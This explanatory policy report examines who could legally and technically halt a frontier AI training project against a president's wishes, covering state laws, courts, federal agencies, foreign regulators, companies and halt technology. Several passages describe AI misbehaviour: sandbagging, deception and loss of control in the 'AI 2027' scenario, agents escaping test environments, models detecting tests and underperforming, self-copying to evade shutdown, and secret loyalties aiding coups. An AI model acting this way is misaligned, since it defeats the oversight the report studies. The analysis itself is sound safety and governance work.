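On Friday 25 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused training of its most capable models. The following Monday, Florida's attorney general asked a state judge to bar the company from developing any new model without approval from an independent third party. OpenAI could stop at once because it controls its own training runs, but Florida needed a court order, which might not have been enforceable outside the state.

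The table compares the bodies that might try to stop a project against the president's wishes. The times are rough estimates.

| Body | What it can order | Can the president overrule it? | How fast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York, under their AI safety laws | Reports and disclosures, but no halt | Only with a court ruling or a new federal law | Months, because fines need a lawsuit or a hearing |
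| State attorneys general | Nothing directly, but they can ask a judge for an injunction | No, but he can back the company in court | Weeks or months |
| Permit offices | No building, or no turbines, without a permit | Sometimes, at federal sites | Months |
| Inspectors general | Nothing, but they can investigate and report | Yes, by dismissing them | Days for a warning, months for a report |
| Government Accountability Office | Nothing, but it can audit and report to Congress | He can't dismiss its head but can withhold some records | Months |
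| Federal Trade Commission | An end to unfair or deceptive practices | Yes, by dismissing commissioners | Months or years |
| European Commission | Withdrawal of a model from the European market | No, but he can retaliate | Probably months |
| Governments that host data centres | Power cuts or closure of a site | No, but he can retaliate | Hours |
| The company | A complete halt | Sometimes, by pressure or a legal order | Hours |

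### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. These summaries may alert California to a dangerous model that the public has never seen, although the company writes them.

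Nothing in SB 53 lets an official stop a model. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, for example if a company keeps training after reaching a level of danger at which its framework promised a pause. But if idle chips cost the company $4 million a day, as in the earlier example of a secret training run, the maximum fine for that violation equals the cost of six hours of downtime. The company could also rewrite its framework, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

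SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body, so a Pentagon contract that forbade any disclosure about a model could cancel the duty to report to California. Cities can't fill the gap, because SB 53 overrides any local rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, dropped that ban and moved closer to California's law, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a company's first violation and $3 million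 for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

One clause of the final Act resembles a licence requirement, because it bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. But the statement mainly lists the company's owners, addresses and contacts. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) sets the penalty for failing to file it at $1,000 a day, so a 100-day training run without a statement would incur $100,000 in penalties. The Act covers only models with some connection to New York, and it doesn't cover government bodies, so a federal laboratory would not have to file.

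Other states are adding outside checks. Ya Libnan's *Newsom’s big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that California passed two laws on independent verification in September. Governor Gavin Newsom then issued an order to speed them up and to address kill switches. Illinois requires a yearly outside report on whether companies follow their own frameworks, while a Massachusetts bill would require independent tests of the models every four months. Such checks could give a state early evidence of danger, but somebody would still need the power to act on that evidence to stop a training run.

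### What attorneys general can do

Florida's attorney general, the Republican James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026. Prosecutors had earlier reviewed the ChatGPT conversations of the man accused of a shooting at Florida State University, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). Uthmeier's September motion cites statements by the company's own people as evidence of danger, including Paul Christiano, a new board member, who had said he saw "a meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

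The Florida attorney general's motion against OpenAI relies on a consumer protection law under which injunctions are "effective throughout the state". Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* casts doubt on whether such an order would have force elsewhere. A Florida judge could restrict how OpenAI offers ChatGPT to Floridians, but stopping a training run in Texas would mean controlling work in another state.

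OpenAI could argue that this interferes with interstate commerce, which the Constitution puts under Congress's control. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even those raised in other states. But California was regulating sales within the state. No court appears to have granted Uthmeier's request to stop development.

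Delaware and California have more influence over OpenAI because a nonprofit controls the company and the two states' attorneys general supervise charities. In October 2025 the attorneys general let OpenAI restructure in return for written commitments. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Its safety and security committee can demand safeguards, including a halt to a model's release. On safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.

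The two attorneys general cannot order a halt themselves, but they receive advance notice of major changes in how OpenAI is run and could sue if it broke its commitments. The committee's power to halt a release may not extend to training or internal use. The president cannot cancel these commitments, which rest on state law, but a valid federal order would override them in a conflict.

More states may soon try. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won attorney general offices from Republicans in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas in November. Texas matters most because it has some of the largest AI data centres. But a new attorney general would still have to show a judge which law a lab had broken.

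### Permits, power and water

A data centre needs building permits, electricity and often a lot of cooling water, and it may need air permits for its generators. State and local bodies control much of this. They have the most power before construction, when refusing a single permit can stop a project. After the site opens, an agency usually has to prove a violation, which the owner can then fix.

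A 2025 law also lets Texas order power cuts to large new data centres when the grid is close to failing. The law is meant to prevent blackouts, so an official who used it to stop a training run would probably lose in court. A permit office that cited water use when its real concern was AI would have a similar problem. The lab could also move its work to another state. Local resistance can therefore slow a project's growth more easily than it can stop a run that has already begun.

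President Trump has complained about this local power, warning that "one hostile actor" among the states could block a company's plans, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). The law firm Moore & Van Allen says the national standard he proposed would still leave states some control over data centre infrastructure.

### Federal efforts to override the states

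On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws that he considered too burdensome. It told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge those laws, and told the Commerce Department to list the ones that conflicted with national policy. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

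The order did not cancel any state law. Congress can override state laws by statute, as it did when it barred states from regulating airline fares, but it has not done so for AI. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that the Commerce Department must refer a law to the task force, the Justice Department must sue, and a judge must block the law. According to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, the Justice Department argues, among other things, that state laws interfere with interstate commerce or conflict with existing federal rules.

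The campaign's clearest success came in Colorado, without a court ruling. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block a state law against discrimination by AI systems, arguing among other things that it would have to retrain its Grok model to comply. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later (The National Law Review, *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*, 2026). On 14 May Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one. The department also backed xAI against a Minnesota ban on AI tools that make fake nude images (Constantin, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, 2026).

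Neither law concerned catastrophic risk, but a state that tried to halt a training run could expect the same opposition. In July the Federal Trade Commission also proposed a policy statement declaring that federal rules implicitly override laws like Colorado's where they conflict. The privacy group EPIC replied that the agency has no power to override state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, made a similar point about the December order (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). States have kept passing AI laws, and nearly half the country's attorneys general asked Congress in September not to override them (Steele, *AGs Push Congress To Regulate AI But Not Preempt State Laws*, 2026).

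A president would have a stronger position against the states if the government ran the project itself. States generally cannot regulate federal activities unless Congress clearly allows it. In *Hancock v. Train* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled that Kentucky could not make federal facilities obtain state air permits. Congress changed the law the next year to let states require them, but it also let the president exempt a federal facility for a year at a time if doing so was in the country's "paramount interest". A president could use that exemption to keep a government data centre's turbines running.

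Contractors have less protection. They must normally obey general state laws, but a state may not single them out. In 2022 the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Washington State law that made it easier for federal contractors' workers at the Hanford nuclear site to claim compensation. A state could therefore enforce its ordinary air-pollution rules at a contractor's data centre, but it could not pass a law aimed only at contractors on the president's AI project.

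### Inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office

An inspector general can read an agency's files, demand documents from its contractors and report what she finds, but she cannot order the agency to stop anything. If she finds a particularly serious problem, she can report it to the agency's head, who must send the report to Congress within seven days. The defence secretary can block an investigation by his department's inspector general on national security grounds, but must then give Congress his reasons.

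On 24 January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals were unlawful, but she did not reinstate the inspectors because Trump could dismiss them again after giving notice. An inspector general who criticised the president's AI project would know she might lose her job within weeks.

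The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, is better protected from the president. Its head serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can remove him. But in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws, so Congress can't give him the power to shut down an AI project. The office can sue an agency for records, though the president can keep some intelligence files from it. Its audits of private companies mostly concern their federal contracts.

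### The Federal Trade Commission after *Trump v. Slaughter*

The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive or unfairly harm consumers. In 2021 it made the photo app Everalbum delete face recognition models developed with users' photos. The commission might act against an AI lab that lied about its safety tests, but it would have to show a breach of consumer law, and the case could take years.

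Congress had tried to protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from political pressure by letting the president dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. In March 2025 Trump dismissed two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service did not fit his priorities. Slaughter sued, and on 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court upheld her dismissal, six to three, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The ruling overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected the commission. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that officials who exercise the president's power must answer to him.

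The Supreme Court's ruling lets presidents dismiss the heads of most independent agencies, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026). The ruling left open whether some bodies, such as the Federal Reserve, might be exceptions. The law professor Gillian Metzger told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the ruling's "extraordinarily broad" language could give Trump direct control over nearly all federal employees. If later courts read it that way, even career staff who test AI models would have little protection against dismissal.

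The decision also weakens proposals for an independent AI regulator. If Congress created the expert board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposed, the president could probably dismiss its members for voting to stop a project he wanted. Under *Bowsher*, Congress couldn't prevent this by reserving the removal power for itself. It could still write a ban directly into law, which would leave the president less to decide.

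### Foreign governments

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It can demand information and test a model. If it finds a breach, or serious evidence of a danger across Europe, it can require the company to add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. No American regulator has such a power. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

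The Digital Omnibus, a set of changes that took effect in July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Those duties are separate from the rules for general-purpose models.

Withdrawing a model from the European market would not stop training in the United States. The EU AI Act generally exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, and it exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Still, a company that left Europe could lose many customers, and one that stayed might change its model worldwide to avoid running two versions.

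A regulator can get a service withdrawn quickly. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy within about a day. OpenAI restored service four weeks later, after making changes to protect privacy. People in other countries could use ChatGPT throughout.

The president can't overrule a European order, but he can retaliate. In December 2025 the State Department imposed visa restrictions on five people, four of them Europeans, whom it accused of pressing American platforms to censor Americans. Lau and colleagues report that a judge temporarily blocked the restrictions after one of the five sued. A president could also threaten tariffs, although he would need a legal basis other than the emergency law that the Supreme Court ruled out for that purpose in February.

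Countries that host data centres have more direct power. The United Arab Emirates, where OpenAI and its partners are building a large site, could cut off the electricity within hours. But a company that kept a copy of its weights elsewhere could continue in another data centre if it had enough chips there.

Foreign governments also control much of the chip supply. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips, using machines from the Dutch company ASML. An export ban by Taiwan or the Netherlands would slow the construction of new data centres, but labs could keep using the chips they already own. Taiwan depends on the United States for weapons, so it would be unlikely to defy a president who wanted those chips.

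### The company itself

A company can halt its own project faster than anyone else, and no general law requires it to keep training. In September, OpenAI paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as any work in which those models used tools, after an AI agent got around the restrictions on its training environment and reached a public chatbot. Tom's Hardware reports that this was OpenAI's second pause in less than three months. But OpenAI could decide when to resume, whereas Florida wanted an independent third party to make that decision.

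The chief executive normally makes such decisions, and the board can overrule or replace him. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 for not being consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its main investor and cloud supplier, offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The directors had the legal power to remove him, but they could not keep the company running without the support of its staff and main investor.

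A president can also pressure a company's board. According to Lau and colleagues, Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia on 12 November 2026, after admitting to an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. In their account, the board said five days later that it did not intend to bring him back, but had reinstated him by 23 November after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors to do so. That dispute did not concern AI safety, but an AI company's directors could expect similar pressure if they stopped a project the president wanted.

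A cloud supplier could halt a lab that rents its computers. In January 2021 Amazon gave the social network Parler about a day's notice before it stopped hosting the service, and a judge refused to make Amazon restore it. Amazon would have more to lose by cutting off Anthropic, because it has invested in the lab, and doing so might not halt Anthropic, which also rents computing power from Google. Labs that own their data centres would be harder to stop this way.

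Employees can refuse to work on a project. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, in which the company's AI analysed drone footage for the Pentagon. Google decided not to renew the contract, but other companies took over the work. A walkout at a frontier lab today would probably slow its research a great deal, but would have less effect as AI models do more of that research.

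The president might respond to a refusal by invoking the Defense Production Act, if it is still in force. A priority order under the Act could require a cloud supplier to keep serving a defence project, but it could not force engineers to stay, because the Act excludes employment contracts. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic left open whether the government can demand a product that a company does not offer, and an order to a lab to resume training would raise the same question.

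A contract makes it harder for a company to back out. If the company stopped promised work, the government could claim damages and hire a competitor. The company may also be unable to switch off models it has already delivered. If Anthropic's board halted every model on the company's own computers, the copy of Claude installed at the Pentagon would keep running.

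## How would a leak and an attempted halt play out in practice?

The United States has not yet had a public fight over a leaked safety memo about an unreleased AI model. The most detailed account of one is in *AI 2027* (2025), a fictional scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors that describes month by month how an American company might build AI systems that outperform their makers. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher who refused to sign the company's exit agreement. Vice President JD Vance has read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

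### A leak in fiction

In the story, a company called OpenBrain keeps its best model, Agent-4, for internal use and relies on it for most of its research. In September 2027 the safety team finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some safety research, as if the model had been putting effort into doing that work badly. Tools that monitor the model's internal activity also detect thoughts of deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated tasks. The researchers report this in an internal memo and ask the company to go back to a weaker model while they investigate. Managers hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

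In October a whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times*, and the public hears of Agent-4 for the first time. Soon a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. Congress subpoenas officials, executives and safety researchers, and European leaders demand a pause. The White House, already nervous about the speed of progress, doesn't deny the story. It announces that OpenBrain had been out of control and that the government has now established oversight. It considers replacing the chief executive but drops the idea when employees protest.

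The decision falls to a new Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials, which the White House creates by expanding its contract with OpenBrain. The safety researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents answer that a slowdown would give up America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a treaty at the last minute.

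The story then has two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 after some quick fixes, and humans later lose control of its successors. In the other, it votes 6–4 to slow down, and researchers find enough proof of deception to shut the model down. Kokotajlo and his co-authors considered the first ending more plausible. In either case, two members switching sides would reverse the decision. Neither Congress nor a court has a vote.

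RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises also place the decision inside the executive branch. Participants act out a meeting of the president's senior national security officials and recommend a response to an AI crisis.

### What has happened, and what is invented?

Parts of the story resemble real events. Labs use their strongest models internally before release, and in 2026 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got out of test environments. The protest that saves OpenBrain's chief executive is like the one that brought Sam Altman back in 2023.

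Real employees and companies have been more open to slowing down than those in the story. On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. But endorsing it did not commit either company to stopping on its own.

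The leak has no close parallel. OpenAI disclosed its own breach in July, and Amazon told officials about the flaw in Fable 5. No real committee gives officials a vote on a private lab's internal use of a model. The companies that signed the White House accord promised only to put committees of their own boards in charge.

*AI 2027* also imagines one American company well ahead of the others. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later scenario from the same nonprofit, AI Futures Project, several companies compete. One takes a model off the market after it causes deaths, and the White House places more federal staff at all the leading labs. When several labs are near the front, halting one might only change which lab leads.

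The government in *AI 2027* also plans to use the Defense Production Act, if necessary, to take rival companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain. The Act's general power to take property lapsed in 1953, so a real president would need another legal basis or the companies' agreement.

The least realistic part of the story may be that nobody is shown looking for the whistleblower after the leak. Earlier, OpenBrain sidelines or fires employees who sympathise with AI safety, for fear that they might leak, and the government wiretaps staff to catch spies. The real leak investigations of 2026 suggest that a White House would start looking for the source within days.

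### A hypothetical leak under three kinds of control

The following case is invented. A project relies on an unreleased model for most of its research and will finish training a successor in 60 days. Four safety researchers find that the model does worse on safety research than on other work of equal difficulty. They write a memo recommending that the project stop using the model and pause the training run until they know why. A newspaper publishes the memo on day 0. The president wants the work to continue.

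The times in the table are rough estimates based on the deadlines and cases in earlier sections. The contractor's work and the government's project are both classified.

| | Independent company | Cleared contractor | Government-run project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows before the leak | Perhaps hundreds of employees, and the board if managers told it | Cleared staff on the contract and the officials who supervise it | Project staff, a few senior officials and perhaps some committee leaders in Congress |
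| Who may lawfully confirm the memo to the public | The company | Officials with power to declassify it | Officials with power to declassify it |
| Who can stop the work against the president's wishes | The chief executive or board, in hours | The chief executive or board, in hours, but probably in breach of contract | Project managers, until the president replaces them |
| When Congress can get an insider's account | Days, if an employee volunteers it | About 21 days through the intelligence complaint procedure, if nobody obstructs it | About 21 days through the same procedure |
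| When a court might first rule | About 3 weeks, if the lab has broken a law | Later, if the government claims state secrets | Perhaps never, for the same reason |
| When Congress could impose a halt | Months, by a law passed over a veto | Months, by the same route | Months, by a law or a cut in funding |

The independent company's board can stop the run on the day the story appears. It can also publish the test results and invite outsiders to repeat the tests. A state attorney general may go to court, but poor performance on safety research is not in itself illegal.

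The contractor's board has the same control over its computers but can't explain its decision without revealing secrets. An employee who confirms the memo to a reporter risks prison. If a colleague complains to an inspector general on day 0, Congress may have the details by day 21. Congress would then have 39 days to act, far less than a new law normally takes.

A manager who suspends training in the government's own project can expect a call from the White House. Staff could refuse to work, but the model already does most of the research. Cutting off the money would take a new law, and the project might already have enough to pay for the remaining 60 days.

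In all three versions, only the people running the project can act in time. The versions differ in how much those people depend on the president.

The president could stop the government-run version of the project most easily, because he could order everything to stop the same day. Many federal contracts let officials suspend a contractor's work for up to 90 days, but only the work done under the contract. An export-control letter could reach the independent company within a day, as one did at Anthropic, without stopping the training run.

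The memo might also be wrong, since a model can do badly at safety research for innocent reasons. A two-week pause to repeat the tests would use up about a quarter of a two-month lead over a rival. That loss matters, but it is much smaller than the loss from an indefinite halt, and the new results would give the board or the president better evidence for the larger decision.

### What a technical halt requires

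Authority to order a halt is useless if nobody can carry it out. Barnett and Scher use the term "Off Switch" for the technology, laws and institutions that would let governments halt AI development on demand. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates how ready the technical parts are, where "high" means that no technical hurdle remains and "low" means that there is no working prototype.

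Enforcing a halt starts with finding the clusters, the groups of linked chips that do the training. For one lab, this mostly means asking the company and its cloud suppliers, and checking their answers against chip sales and electricity use. A national or global halt would also have to cover chips whose owners hide them. Barnett and colleagues give high ratings to sales records and inspections, but a low one to chips that securely report their own location.

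Stopping a training run is simple once officials know where it is. An operator can end the program or cut the power. But in a highly secure project, the data centre would have no outside connection, so the president could not switch it off remotely. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that the president give the order to a designated person inside the project. Senior staff would take turns in this role, and whoever held it would stay away from the model in case the model had learned to manipulate people.

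Stopping training while letting the same chips serve customers is harder, because inspectors would need to tell the two kinds of work apart without seeing everything a company does. Controls built into chips might do this, but Barnett and colleagues give them a low rating. Switching off whole data centres is easier to check but would be far more disruptive, because hospitals, businesses and government agencies would lose the models they already use.

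Officials would next have to secure every copy of the weights. Training normally spreads copies across many chips and saves earlier versions. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), the weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which would fit on a portable hard drive. Nobody has a reliable way to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. Officials would therefore have to seal the storage, control who enters and watch for signs that somebody is running the model elsewhere. They would also need a list of copies already delivered to customers such as the Pentagon.

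Compliance checks then continue for as long as the halt lasts. Inspectors can visit data centres and interview researchers, and insiders can report violations if the law protects them. Between rival countries, the crudest method is to disconnect the chips and let the other side's inspectors check. Choussat and Khoja think an international slowdown could start whenever politicians want one. The readiness ratings support this claim much better for a blunt shutdown of known data centres than for a precise ban that leaves ordinary AI services running.

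All of this assumes the model is still where its developer put it. If it had copied itself to other computers, investigators would have to trace each copy, for example through its internet address. Barnett and colleagues mention shutting down parts of the power grid or destroying electronics with electromagnetic pulses as last resorts, but they don't know whether even these would work against a model spread across personal computers.

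### How governments could lose the ability to stop AI

In a paper published in August 2026, Barnett examines what could make a future halt impossible even if governments wanted one. He starts from a plan in which countries ban training runs above a certain size, gather large clusters into monitored data centres and restrict research that would make the size limit useless. He lists 15 developments that could defeat the plan, and considers five almost impossible to reverse, six difficult to reverse and four reversible.

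Most AI computing power now sits in a fairly small number of large data centres, and few factories can make the chips. But smuggling, secret stockpiles and ordinary sales to many small buyers could scatter chips too widely to track. Better methods of training one model across several small sites would make those scattered chips more useful.

Progress in training methods would weaken any limit on size. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today, a run of the same length two years later would need about 11,000 chips at the slow rate, but fewer than 30 at the fast one. Inspectors could probably find the larger cluster, but the smaller one might fit in an office.

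The biggest change would come when somebody trains a dangerous model, because training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips but a finished model can run on a few. A government that had been monitoring large training runs would then have to monitor small clusters too. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could substantially help build a catastrophic successor. Labs already use AI for much of their research, so by that definition this change may be close or may already have happened.

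Political obstacles could also grow if people and businesses come to depend on AI, companies lobby harder or rival states refuse inspections. Barnett recommends that governments track chips, require developers to report dangerous abilities and begin talks between the United States and China now. He argues that nobody can know in advance where the point of no return lies, so governments that wait for a clear signal could act too late.

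The paper describes ways to fail but doesn't estimate how likely each one is. Like the two earlier papers, it comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt. A government that doubts the case for a halt could still accept much of the paper's advice, because records of chips and dangerous incidents have other security uses.

### The danger of a few people in control

A government-run project would also put a very capable model in the hands of a few people. Coups have usually needed many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse or reveal the plan. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of internal AI use, describes how a company executive and a few trusted researchers might use an unreleased model in place of those people. With unrestricted access to it, they could gradually gain power over an elected government.

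In April 2025, Tom Davidson and two colleagues at the research organisation Forethought described three ways in which AI could make a coup easier. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that obey only them. Developers could build a secret loyalty into a model, which might then pass it on to its successors. Or a small group could keep exclusive access to the strongest AI abilities in areas such as hacking and military planning. Company executives could exploit these openings, and so could heads of state.

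The argument depends on AI systems being able to replace many human helpers and on plotters being able to control those systems reliably. Developers still struggle to control their models, and plotters might have the same trouble. But waiting for proof that a model has a secret loyalty would be risky, because the people best placed to find it might be the ones who put it there.

A selective halt could also concentrate power. If the government in *AI 2027* carried out its plan to give OpenBrain its rivals' data centres, OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power would rise from 20% to 50%. A president could present a similar order as a safety measure while strengthening the lab he preferred. Barnett and Scher rate a US national project as high-risk for locking in harmful rule, and rate even the global halt they prefer as medium-risk.

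### Safeguards for a secret project

The most direct safeguard is to require several people's approval before a project continues. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes checkpoints before training, after the main stage of training, before internal use and whenever a model gets wider access to other systems. At each one, the technical team would have to show that the next step was safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree. Under a two-thirds rule, the fictional committee's 6–4 vote to keep using Agent-4 would have failed.

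The main objection to Hastings-Woodhouse's rules is that they would probably cause long pauses, since she accepts that researchers may be unable to prove a very advanced model safe. A president who believed China was two months behind would be tempted to replace the board, and he could probably do so after *Trump v. Slaughter*.

She would also let any member of the technical staff trigger a short pause, much as Toyota's factory workers can stop the production line. A spy or an opponent of the project could abuse this power, so she would require senior approval for any pause longer than an hour. A weaker version would only let staff request a pause, which would reduce the risk of sabotage but might be too slow in an emergency.

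Mandatory notice to Congress would make a warning harder to suppress. The government already uses a system called CRITIC to send urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a similar system for dangerous AI abilities, with alerts going to the board, executive officials and the project's own audit and risk teams. A law could add the leaders of the relevant congressional committees.

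Officials would object that every extra recipient makes a leak more likely, and members of Congress can read secrets aloud in a hearing without being prosecuted. That immunity would also make the notice useful if a president ignored the warning. Limiting the notice to a few leaders would reduce the risk, but they would need technical advisers with security clearances to understand it.

Outside auditors with security clearances could check the project's claims. Congress has created special inspectors general for the reconstruction of Afghanistan and the 2008 bank rescue, and Hastings-Woodhouse suggests one for AI. Its staff could come from independent groups such as METR. However, few people know both auditing and frontier AI, and the executive could revoke their clearances. A law could require the executive to notify Congress of each revocation, which would reveal a purge of the auditors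 but not prevent it.

Staff also need a way to dispute a decision. A three-person panel at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews technical objections. Hastings-Woodhouse would let a representative speak for an employee who wants to stay anonymous, but in a team of ten, colleagues might still guess who had complained.

Published rules for shutdown would specify in advance which test results require a pause, who must order it and what evidence would let work resume. Officials who departed from a rule would have to explain why publicly, at least where the test results were not secret. However, whoever writes the rules can politicise them by setting the limits so that a favoured project never reaches them. The tests are also unreliable, since a model may detect that it is being tested and underperform. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore proposes requiring staff to report dangerous abilities well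 before they reach the level that requires a pause.

Measures that protect against a power grab can make a halt harder. Barnett wants chips to stay in a few large data centres, where inspectors can find them. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, partly by spreading power across more companies and countries, as Axios reported. That would make it harder for one group to dominate, but a halt would then need the cooperation of more companies and governments.
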